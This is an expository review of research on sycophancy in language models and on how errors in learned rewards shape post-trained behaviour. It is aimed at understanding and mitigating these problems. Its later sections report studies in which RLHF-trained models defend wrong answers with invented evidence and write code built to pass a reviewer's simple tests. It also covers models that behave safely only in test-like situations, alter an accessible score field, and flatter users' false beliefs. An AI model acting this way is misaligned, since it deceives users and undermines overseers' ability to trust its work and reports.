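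A harder conflict to resolve concerns how often base models follow misleading cues in the prompt. De Marez and colleagues and Yao and colleagues found that base models often follow a wrong claim. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added misleading cues to prompts, including a user's suggested answer and misleading worked examples. Four of their five base models switched from a right answer to a wrong one only 0.2% to 4% as many times as their post-trained versions. Llama 3.1's base model did so only 11 times.

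Gupta and colleagues report counts, so a base model that got fewer questions right without a cue also had fewer correct answers to lose. That could explain part of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. In the base models' activations, the researchers found a clearer trace of a user's suggested answer than of the other cues, which is at least compatible with the other two studies.

Their fifth base model, Qwen2.5, followed the cues more often than its post-trained version. Qwen2.5's developers had used post-trained models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. Huang and Cai saw a similar effect in OLMo 3 7B when its developers added instruction data near the end of pretraining. Within 2,000 training steps, the extra share of verdicts that the model abandoned under an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points. A base model may therefore already have learned from assistant-like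 text, and when sycophancy appears depends partly on when developers add that text.

Across 29 lineages, Huang and Cai found that post-training typically raised or lowered yielding by 11 points. Their base models yielded more than those of Yao and colleagues, but the tests differed. Huang and Cai wrote the first verdict themselves, so it could be one that the model would never have given and was therefore less likely to keep.

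### When is it reasonable to give way?

Changing an answer is sometimes reasonable. An uncertain model should give some weight to a user who may know better, and should do so more readily when its margin is small.

In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how far uncertainty explains why seven post-trained models, including GPT-5.4, yield to suggested answers. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and computed the entropy of those answers. They then asked the question again with fewer options, suggested a new wrong answer, and gave the model a chance to switch.

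| Questions | Switched when all samples had agreed | Switched when samples had varied |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

The models differed widely. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched answers 7% of the time when its samples had agreed and 77% of the time when they had varied.

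Guo and colleagues call it "pure sycophancy" when a model switches its answer after giving the same one in every sample, and they attribute this to alignment training, but their evidence is limited. An answer with 99% probability has a 37% chance of appearing in all 100 samples, so some of the unanimous answers had margins small enough for an ordinary push to overcome. The researchers also tested no base models, so they could not show what alignment training added. And post-trained models are often overconfident, so unanimous samples don't prove that a model knows the answer.

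*BASIL* (2025) uses a stricter standard, Bayes' rule. It measures how much a model's stated probabilities change after the model sees new evidence, and compares that change with the one the rule requires. For the same evidence, the rule shifts log-odds equally at every level of confidence. The fairly even pushes that Yao and colleagues measured for claims in the prompt roughly fit this pattern. With even pushes, flips become rarer as margins grow.

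The conversation results don't fit the idea that the model treats the user's answer as evidence, unless it considers the user almost infallible. Mistral Instruct's typical lead over its second choice was at least 14 in chat format. The user's answer would justify overturning a lead of 14 only if the user were more than a million times as likely to name the rival answer if it were right as if it were wrong. Yao and colleagues therefore describe this behavior as compliance.

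### Teaching a model when to defer

A low flip rate is not a good target by itself. As *Are You Sure?* points out, a model that never changed its answer would score perfectly, but few people would want to use it. Yang and Yeung tried to train a model that changes its answer only when it should.

The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct clues of known reliability, so they could calculate how confident it should be in its answer. A source then contradicted that answer. In the first experiment, the preference data rewarded the model for resisting bare pressure and for accepting testimony, but the labels did not depend on whether the source was reliable. As the researchers gave more weight to accepting testimony, the model went from following reliable sources 0% of the time to 97%. It also stopped rejecting sources that were no better than a coin toss, which it had rejected 85% of the time at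 the lowest weight. Before this training, it had followed 67% of the reliable sources and rejected 52% of the useless ones. Training had changed how deferential the model was in general and weakened its ability to tell reliable sources from useless ones.

In the second experiment, each source stated how often it was right, and the preference data rewarded switching only if that rate was higher than the confidence the clues justified. If a source is right 75% of the time, the model should give up an answer it holds with 70% confidence but keep one it holds with 80%. After DPO on these examples, the model made the right choice 84% of the time, compared with 64% before. The reliability it required before switching rose from about 75% for answers with 60% confidence to about 89% for answers with 90% confidence. SFT on the same correct responses reached only 50%, while a second preference method,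 IPO, reached 86%.

Preference optimization can therefore make a model's deference depend on its confidence, but only if the training data reward treating firmly and loosely held answers differently. Without such data, it produced a general tendency to yield or resist. This may partly explain why Qwen2.5 Instruct and Mistral Instruct treat their firmest answers so differently, though checking this would require their training data.

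Unlike on ordinary factual questions, the model's confidence in this experiment came from clues in the prompt, not from pretraining. The trained model also trusted sources' claims about their own reliability. When an independent audit contradicted such a claim, the model followed the audit only 25% of the time, compared with 46% before training. A user who falsely claimed to be right 95% of the time could therefore often overturn an answer that deserved 90% confidence.

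## How errors in a learned reward enter behavior

Yang and Yeung set their own preference labels, so they knew what they were rewarding. Developers who train a reward model on human comparisons know much less about what they are rewarding, because the model learns whatever helps it predict which response people chose, including qualities that nobody meant to reward.

### Where the errors come from

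Even a slight preference among raters becomes part of the reward. If people choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal responses 56% of the time, that response receives a reward 0.24 higher under the standard model of human choice.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined which features of a response people prefer. They used 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful response. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model predicted the workers' choices from those features. With the other features held equal, a single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by up to about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though workers also tended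 to prefer truthful responses.

A six-point effect is small, but with β at 0.1 it lowers an answer's probability from 50% to 8%, or from 99% to 90%, at the exact solution.

The same researchers tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but it scored lower 45% of the time on the misconceptions that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. People also chose the correction less reliably on those misconceptions. The test was severe because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each endorsing response from 4,096 samples.

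More recent evidence suggests that raters only weakly prefer responses that agree with the user, and that this preference depends on who the raters are and what they are asked to do. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far responses in three datasets endorsed the user's claims, and whether those claims were valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters chose the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

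| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on many such cases may learn to reward agreement in general, including with users who are wrong, even if no rater made a mistake.

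Some reward models favor agreement with the user even on questions they otherwise score correctly. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, each only on questions where it scored the right answer highest when the user suggested nothing. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models scored it above the right one between 24% and 63% of the time. The model that led a standard leaderboard did so 31% of the time.

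*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that raters can also favor longer responses, or responses that match their own beliefs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) adds bulleted lists and jargon, which a reward model may treat as signs of quality if they often appear in preferred responses. Every reward model that Fein and colleagues tested scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated confidently than when it was introduced by "I'm not entirely sure". An older model scored long responses higher, while several newer ones, trained on data chosen to remove that bias, penalized length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one.

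The problem persists when a language model replaces human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with GRPO, using scoring instructions that emphasized values they had selected as likely to favor agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately 3 percentage points more often than one trained on instructions that played down those values.

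### When optimization makes a model more sycophantic

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when optimizing a flawed reward makes sycophancy more common. When a user states a false belief, the model can either agree with it or correct it. Optimization increases agreement if agreeing responses are overrepresented among the reference model's high-reward responses.

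To make this precise, let q be the reference model's probability of agreeing. Let A be the average of exp(reward/β) over its agreeing responses, weighted by how likely each one is, and let C be the same average over its corrections. At the exact solution,

change in the probability of agreeing = q(1 − q) × (A − C) / Z

where Z = qA + (1 − q)C. Agreement therefore rises if A is greater than C and falls if A is smaller. (Shapira and colleagues define β the other way up, so that a larger value means stronger optimization.) When β is large, comparing A with C amounts to comparing average rewards. When β is small, the highest-scoring responses dominate both averages.

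Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect nearly disappears when the reference model is confident in its own knowledge, because q(1 − q) is then close to zero. This is true only if A isn't much larger than C, since a large enough push overcomes any margin.

### An example with four responses

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it does. The reference model has four possible responses.

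| Response | Reference probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees briefly | 30% | 0 |
| Agrees warmly and invents an explanation | 10% | 3 |
| Corrects the user briefly | 30% | 1 |
| Corrects the user and explains | 30% | 2 |

Corrections have an average reward of 1.5 and agreeing responses 0.75, but the highest-scoring response is an agreeing one. The next table shows how often the model agrees at the exact solution. The last column is for a more confident model, which starts out agreeing only 1% of the time but has the same rewards and the same mix of responses within each type.

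| β | Shift in log-odds toward agreeing | Agreement, starting from 40% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.15 | 36% | 0.9% |
| 1 | +0.13 | 43% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | +1.19 | 69% | 3.2% |
| 0.25 | +3.29 | 95% | 21% |
| 0.1 | +9.31 | 99.99% | 99% |

Weak optimization against this reward makes the model slightly less sycophantic, but strong optimization makes it agree almost always. A developer who compared only average rewards, or tested only a short training run, could wrongly conclude that the reward was safe. Shapira and colleagues also construct the reverse case, in which agreement gets a higher reward on average but strong optimization favors a rare, very high-scoring correction.

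Counting how often raters prefer agreement can similarly mislead about which type of response has the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if the standard model of human choice fits the raters, this depends on the average log-odds of raters choosing an agreeing response over a correcting one. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer the agreeing response in 54% of comparisons, but its average reward is 0.09 lower than a correction's, because the few responses that almost always lose pull the average log-odds below zero.

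### How often rewards favor agreement

To measure how often reward models score agreement above accuracy, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken guess or an "Are you sure?" challenge to factual questions. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that put accuracy first, then scored them with three public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

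They then drew N responses to each prompt from another model and kept the one with the highest reward (best-of-N sampling). As N grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where agreement received a higher reward and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts for small reward gaps. A version of that model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the SFT model it started from.

The 30% to 40% figure is approximate. The two sets of responses came from different instructions, so they may also have differed in length or warmth, and the researchers didn't control for either. At least one prompt also involved a matter of taste, a favorite color, where agreeing with the user isn't really an error.

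Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning with the Claude 2 reward model, but best-of-N sampling with the same reward model reduced two forms. A reward model can score agreement above correction on some prompts and still reduce sycophancy overall, if it scores correction higher on most of the others.

### Penalizing agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief. The corrected objective is

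average of (reward − λ × agreement) − β × KL divergence

where agreement is 1 if the response endorses the false belief and 0 otherwise. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising above its starting level is

λ = β × log(A/C)

or zero if A is smaller than C. They prove that, among all models that agree no more often than the reference model, the one this produces is closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary training.

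In the four-response example with β at 0.5, the penalty is 0.59, which keeps agreement with the false belief at 40%, whereas ordinary training would have raised it to 69%. However, the penalty does not affect which agreeing responses the model prefers. The warm response with the invented explanation still goes from a quarter of the agreeing responses to over 99% of them, which makes the model's agreement much more persuasive.

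The penalty also can't remove sycophancy that the model had before preference optimization. Developers can apply it only if they can tell which users are wrong and which responses agree with them. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with the penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

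It may be hard to penalize only agreement with wrong answers. Fein and colleagues tried to remove several biases from a reward model by deleting each bias's direction from the model's activations. This worked fairly well for length and hedging. For agreement, they found no setting that reduced support for users' wrong answers without making something else worse, such as reducing support for their right ones.

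A penalty on one bias can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using GRPO and penalized long responses. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so the model may have retained many of the answers it stopped giving. A penalty on agreement could also have side effects, which developers would see only by testing the trained model on more than sycophancy.

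### Where the model and the reward disagree

Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, look for reward errors where the reward strongly favors a response that is unlikely under the starting model, or penalizes a likely one. They assume that the starting model is already good, so a reward that agrees with it can do little harm, and the risk is greatest in these cases of disagreement.

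To find these cases, they sample several responses to a prompt and compute a conflict score for each one:

conflict score = | standardized reward − standardized log-probability |

The method standardizes each reward and log-probability by subtracting the average over the sampled responses and dividing by the standard deviation. A response whose reward is one standard deviation above average and whose log-probability is one below has a conflict score of 2. The method selects a prompt if the model's and the reward's rankings of the responses agree poorly and the average conflict score exceeds a threshold.

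The reward model may contain knowledge that the language model lacks, so a conflict between them isn't necessarily a mistake. Liu and colleagues call this "complementary knowledge". They use "shared ignorance" for conflicts in which both models lack the relevant knowledge, so neither can correct the other. Their examples come from safety training.

| Conflict | Complementary knowledge | Shared ignorance |
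|---|---|---|
| Unlikely response, high reward | The reward encourages a safe response | The reward encourages a harmful response |
| Likely response, low reward | The reward discourages a harmful response | The reward discourages a harmless response |

The scores can't distinguish the two columns, so Liu and colleagues send all strong conflicts for more feedback, retrain the reward model on that feedback, and then run PPO.

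In the safety experiment, the language model was trained on examples from seven categories of harm and the much smaller reward model on examples from eight, with one category in common. In the helpfulness experiment, each model was trained on a different but partly overlapping 30% of HH-RLHF. A stronger reward model or GPT-4o provided feedback in place of human raters. The table shows the results with GPT-4o feedback and the highest conflict threshold in each experiment.

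| Training | Safety score (lower is safer) | Helpfulness score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with the original reward | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| PPO after feedback on random responses | −1.46 | 1.06 |
| PPO after feedback on high-conflict responses | −3.53 | 3.31 |

Feedback on conflicts helped more than the same amount of feedback on random responses. Liu and colleagues also emphasize that a higher threshold gave better results with fewer responses to label. In the safety experiment, raising the threshold from 1.4 to 1.6 improved the score from 1.31 to −3.53 (lower is better). But the score with random responses also improved, from 2.04 to −1.46, when their number was reduced by the same amount. Something other than selecting stronger conflicts therefore caused most of the gain from the higher threshold.

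The conflict score is also a poor measure of confidence. Standardizing removes the size of the differences between responses, so log-probabilities of −1, −2 and −3 give the same result as −10, −20 and −30. Longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities, so a reward model that scores them higher will seem to conflict with the language model even if both rank the content the same way. The comparison will also usually miss rival answers that the language model almost never gives, because it includes only responses the language model generated.

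### Undecided answers and overruled answers

Shapira and colleagues see the danger in cases where the starting model is uncertain, and Liu and colleagues see it in cases where the reward outweighs the model's preference. Both can be right, because reward errors that are small relative to β mostly change answers the model was uncertain about, while large ones can overturn confident answers. In the four-response example, setting β to 0.5 raises agreement by 29 percentage points when it starts at 40%, but by only 2 points when it starts at 1%. Setting β to 0.1 raises it by 60 points from 40% and by 98 points from 1%.

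Sampling also gives confident answers some protection from reward errors, both in best-of-N and in reinforcement learning. If the model agrees 1% of the time, best-of-N with 64 samples can raise that to at most 47%, even if the reward always scores agreement highest. If the model agrees 40% of the time, 8 samples can raise that to as much as 98%.

The effect of a reward error also depends on which questions it affects. The Claude 2 reward model favored misconceptions most often when they were plausible to Claude 2 itself, so many of its errors fell where the language model's margin in favor of the correct answer was small. But the reward models tested by Fein and colleagues favored users' wrong answers even on questions the reward models could answer correctly. A language model may be confident about many of the same questions, and its margin is then the main protection against learning the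 wrong answer.

These two kinds of damage require different checks. People can review cases where the reward strongly conflicts with the model's ranking of its responses, and so catch reward errors before training replaces a good answer. This review may miss a small bias on questions where the model has no clear answer, because its ranking there mostly reflects wording. For those questions, developers could look for prompts on which the model gives conflicting answers across samples and check which answer the reward scores higher.

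Neither check is much use when the language model and the reward model make the same mistake. If both prefer a wrong answer, the conflict score is low and the samples agree. Liu and colleagues treat agreement as low risk because they assume a strong starting model, but there is reason to expect shared mistakes.

### Values that reward models inherit

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model, often one that has also been through some post-training, and training it further on comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

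Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while a Llama-based one scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. Across 54 versions of such questions, the new study found that Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher and Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The probabilities that the pretrained Gemma and Llama models gave to these words differed in the same way.

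Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings, to see whether more preference data would remove the difference. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference shrank during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took around 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that much training.

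Values inherited from pretraining can therefore affect behavior twice. The language model starts with a preference, which the KL penalty helps preserve, and the reward model may add a similar one. Suppose both models come from the same family, the language model favors "freedom" over "love" by 1 in log-odds, and the reward model scores "freedom" 0.3 higher. With β at 0.1, the exact solution favors "freedom" by 1 + 0.3/0.1 = 4 in log-odds, or about 98% to 2%, even if human raters have no preference between the two.

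Post-training may therefore not always settle undecided behavior according to what people want. On questions that the comparisons rarely cover, the reward may partly reflect the tendencies of another pretrained model. Fein and colleagues cite earlier work in which RLHF performed better when the reward model and the model being trained had matching base models, which gives developers a reason to use the same family for both.

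Christian and colleagues studied values expressed in single words, so their results don't show how often the two models share factual errors. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, reward models also guessed on unfamiliar questions, which makes shared errors plausible. Comparing reward models built on different base models could reveal an inherited preference like the one for "freedom", but not a bias toward agreement that all of them had learned from the same raters.

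## Whether more pretrained knowledge protects against reward errors

Developers can't remove every error from a reward, so it matters whether a better base model limits the damage. One hypothesis is that if two models get the same post-training on the same flawed reward, the one that learned more in pretraining will pick up fewer of the reward's errors. We can call this the protection hypothesis.

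No published study appears to have directly tested whether more pretrained knowledge protects against reward errors. A direct test would add to a model's knowledge without changing its size, then train it and the original on the same flawed reward. Researchers have instead compared small models with large ones, trained strong models on a weaker model's labels, or replaced the reward with random numbers. These experiments are informative, but each changes something besides knowledge or uses a reward unlike the ones developers worry about.

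The answer probably also depends on what the reward gets wrong.

| What the reward favors | Example | What more knowledge could do |
|---|---|---|
| A falsehood the model can recognize | Agreeing that a week has eight days | Give the true answer a larger margin |
| A manner on which facts are silent | Warmth, length or bulleted lists | Little, since no fact favors one manner over another |
| Work the grader can't check | A program that passes the visible tests but fails on other inputs | Help the model do the work properly, or help it fool the grader |

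A reward error can favor replies that are both false and pleasant, such as one that warmly endorses a user's false belief. Pretrained knowledge counteracts only the falsehood.

### Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels

The most encouraging evidence comes from students that know more than their teachers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know what will happen when people supervise models that understand more than they do, so they let a small model play the part of the people. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they fine-tuned a larger model on those labels, and a second copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their measure of success was

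share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy that had correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied every mistake would recover nothing.

All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest.

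| Task | Share of the gap recovered | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Higher |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size | Lower |
| Predicting which ChatGPT response people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Little |

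On the language datasets, larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though all of them were trained to imitate the supervisor. The protection hypothesis predicts this for falsehoods a model can recognize.

The protection was temporary, though, and the larger model's knowledge seems only to have delayed the learning of errors. With unlimited data, a student that fits its labels perfectly would reproduce every error. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had finished one pass through the data. On the language datasets, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that peak requires the correct labels.

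Burns and colleagues strengthened the protection by adding a term to the loss that reinforces the student's own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. The added term deliberately makes training push less against confident predictions, which the strong reading says ordinary training already does. It would protect confident errors just as well, so it suits a well-calibrated base model better than a post-trained model that is often confidently wrong.

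A student model is also more likely to copy an error that is easy to learn. If a supervisor mislabels 20% of examples with no pattern, a student that answers correctly will still match 80% of the labels, and no other simple rule will do better. But if the supervisor mislabels an example whenever a user has stated a wrong opinion, the rule "agree with the user" predicts the labels perfectly. In early experiments with artificial errors, Burns and colleagues found that students generalized better when the errors were harder to imitate. This may be why large models resisted a weak model's mistakes, yet adopted implanted false beliefs at least as readily as small models when thousands of documents repeated the same claim.

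*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives theoretical limits on how well a strong student model can learn from a weaker supervisor. In classification, the student's accuracy and calibration depend on the supervisor's, and too much training makes the student overfit to the supervisor's labels. In regression, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms the supervisor by at least the amount the two disagree, so training the student until they agree removes this guaranteed advantage.

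The worst result in the table is for predicting human preferences, the task closest to preference optimization. Students that recovered half the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling on language tasks recovered only a tenth of it here. If the supervisor were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 75%, a student that recovered a tenth would reach 61.5%. One possible reason is that pretraining teaches a model many facts but not which of two acceptable replies a rater will choose.

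Burns and colleagues also warn that their setup may make errors look easier to avoid than they will be. Pretraining data contains little that resembles a small model's mistakes, but much that was written by people. More pretraining could therefore make a model better at predicting what a mistaken human rater would approve, as well as at recognizing the mistake.

### Rewards that carry no information

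A reward can be wrong without favoring any particular answer. If it is a random number, right and wrong answers receive the same reward on average, and training has no consistent direction. Confidence should then help, because in the idealized two-option model the typical random shift in the log-odds is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which is about five times smaller for an answer at 99% than for one at 50%. But random shifts still lower a confident answer's probability on average, because it has further to fall than to rise. Equally likely log-odds shifts of 2 in either direction take a 99% answer to 93% or 99.9%, an average of about 96%.

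Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that training on random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a standard math test, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The model already tended to reason by writing code, and it did so more often after training. The researchers attribute the gain from random rewards to the clipping rule in GRPO, which can favor tokens to which the model already gives high probability. Other model families gained much less or got worse.

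The gain may also come partly from memorization. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that the same model could complete over half of the MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60% of their text. Only accurate rewards steadily improved its performance on freshly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorized.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* examines when random rewards help or harm. Clay and colleagues drew each reward at random between 0 and 1 and varied the range of training prompts. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had strong math habits from pretraining, with OLMo 3, whose scores are known not to rise under random rewards.

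| Model | Training prompts | Entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 100 from a math dataset | Stayed low | Better on both math tests |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10,000 from chatbot conversations | Jumped at the first step and stayed high | Little gain on one math test, worse on the other |
| OLMo 3 after SFT | 100 math problems | Fell slightly | Grade-school math fell from 86% to about 32%, general knowledge from 65% to 62% |
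| OLMo 3 after SFT | 10,000 mixed prompts | Rose sharply around step 400 | Math, knowledge and instruction following all collapsed |

Their explanation is that training on a few prompts makes the model more confident in the answers it already tended to give, which helps if those are usually right. Training on many prompts spreads probability over arbitrary responses and erases skills in general.

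This explanation fits Qwen better than OLMo. OLMo 3 initially solved 86% of the grade-school problems, so becoming surer of its usual answers should have preserved most of that score. But it lost more than half of that score while training on the same subject, so high initial accuracy is not enough to protect a model from a meaningless reward. The experiment also changed several things at once, since the broad sets had a hundred times as many prompts, covered other subjects and repeated each prompt less often.

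Clay and colleagues also trained three versions of OLMo 3 with random rewards: the base model, the model after SFT, and the model after DPO. On the broad prompts, entropy took longer to rise in each later version. All three had the same pretraining, so extra pretrained knowledge can't explain the difference. The researchers had predicted this result because the later versions had lower entropy, which suggests that concentrated predictions can slow this kind of damage even when a model has learned no more facts.

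### Larger models trained on the same reward

Rewards that reliably favor the wrong thing are a harder test. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied them in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human raters, and its judgments served as the true score. The researchers used those judgments to train smaller reward models, then optimized language models against the smaller ones. The true score rose for a while and then fell, although the score from the smaller reward model kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gain in the true score followed

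d × (a − b × log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1, and training beyond that point makes the model worse by the standard its designers care about.

They then compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one scored better from the start and gained less from training. But its true score peaked at about the same distance from the starting model, and the gap between the flawed and true scores was about as large. If more pretrained knowledge gave strong protection, the larger model should have shown a smaller gap or a later peak. Enlarging the reward model helped more, letting the true score climb higher before it fell.

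This is weak evidence against a strong form of the protection hypothesis. The comparison covers only two sizes, and most of the prompts were open-ended instructions with no single correct answer. The true score also came from a reward model, so any falsehood that model scored highly would have counted as an improvement.

Greater ability can worsen the effects of reward errors. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings, including traffic control and pandemic policy. More capable agents, such as those with larger networks or more training, often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. One traffic simulation rewarded a high average speed across all cars, although the designers wanted short commutes. Smaller networks let cars merge onto the highway, but networks above a certain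 size learned to hold merging cars back, which kept highway traffic fast while the merging cars waited.

These agents learned from scratch, so they had skill but no pretrained knowledge. A language model could know that blocking an on-ramp defeats the purpose of traffic control, but nothing in the reward would make it act on that knowledge, and more skill would help it find this way of raising its reward sooner.

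### When the reward favors a manner

More pretrained knowledge doesn't obviously protect a model when a reward overvalues warmth, length or a confident tone. For example, knowing that a week has seven days doesn't make a curt "seven" more likely than a friendly one. At the exact solution of the KL-regularized objective, the log-odds of the friendly answer over the curt one shift by their reward difference divided by β, however much the model knows.

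GRPO could make the more knowledgeable model learn such an error faster, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of rewards within the group. Suppose a reward gives 1 point for a right answer and a mistaken bonus of 0.1 for warmth, and half of all responses are warm. If the model is right half the time, the rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.5, and the bonus becomes 0.2 after the division. If the model is always right, its rewards differ only by the warmth bonus, so the standard deviation is 0.05 and the bonus becomes 2. GRPO therefore pushes the model that is always right toward warmth ten times as strongly. This calculation is idealized, and KL penalties or other ways of scaling the advantage would weaken the effect.

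A manner can also spread without earning any bonus of its own if it happens to accompany high reward, as in the simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. If a model's right answers are more assertive than its wrong ones, rewarding correctness will make the model more assertive.

More knowledge might help a little here. Suppose 60% of a model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones sound assertive. A model that is right half the time sounds assertive in 50% of its answers, and training it to be always right would raise that to 60% if nothing else changed. A model that starts out right 99% of the time already sounds assertive in 59.8% of its answers, so the same training would add only 0.2 percentage points. Training would change the more knowledgeable model less, but both models would end up equally assertive.

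### When the grader can't check the work

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied tasks where answers take effort to check. People had three to ten minutes to judge either an answer to a question about a long passage or a program written to solve a coding problem. RLHF made them approve more of the model's answers, but the answers were correct no more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 points on the programs.

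The trained models learned to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence. In programming, they wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests a reviewer was likely to try. Nobody had asked them to deceive, but their reward came from approval, which was easier to raise than accuracy.

Wen and colleagues didn't compare models with different amounts of pretrained knowledge, and the result of such a comparison isn't obvious. Suppose people accept every right answer. If a model is right 60% of the time and people accept half of its wrong answers, they are misled on 20% of questions. Better pretraining might make the model right 80% of the time but also persuasive enough that people accept 90% of its wrong answers. They would then be misled on 18% of questions, a slight improvement, but they would catch only 10% of the wrong answers instead of half.

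Automatic graders have similar gaps. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four test environments, each with a different shortcut. Models learned to behave safely only in situations that looked like tests, to overstate their confidence, to copy text that automatic metrics score highly, and to alter a score field they could access. In some cases, ordinary performance stayed level or improved while the shortcut became more common, so a developer who watched only the usual scores would have missed the problem. Some shortcuts also carried over into later training or became harder to remove once the model had learned them.

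Knowing the right answer helps protect a model against saying something false, but it doesn't protect as much against writing to a score field unless the model is also firmly disposed to leave that field alone.

### When the model aims at the grader

In all these examples, training could reinforce whatever scored well even if the model had no concept of a grader. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on its conclusion. A game-playing agent that steers a boat in circles to collect points exploits its reward without any concept of reward. A reward-seeking model might instead behave well. If it considers cheating on a test of its code but expects the grader to notice, it will solve the problem honestly.

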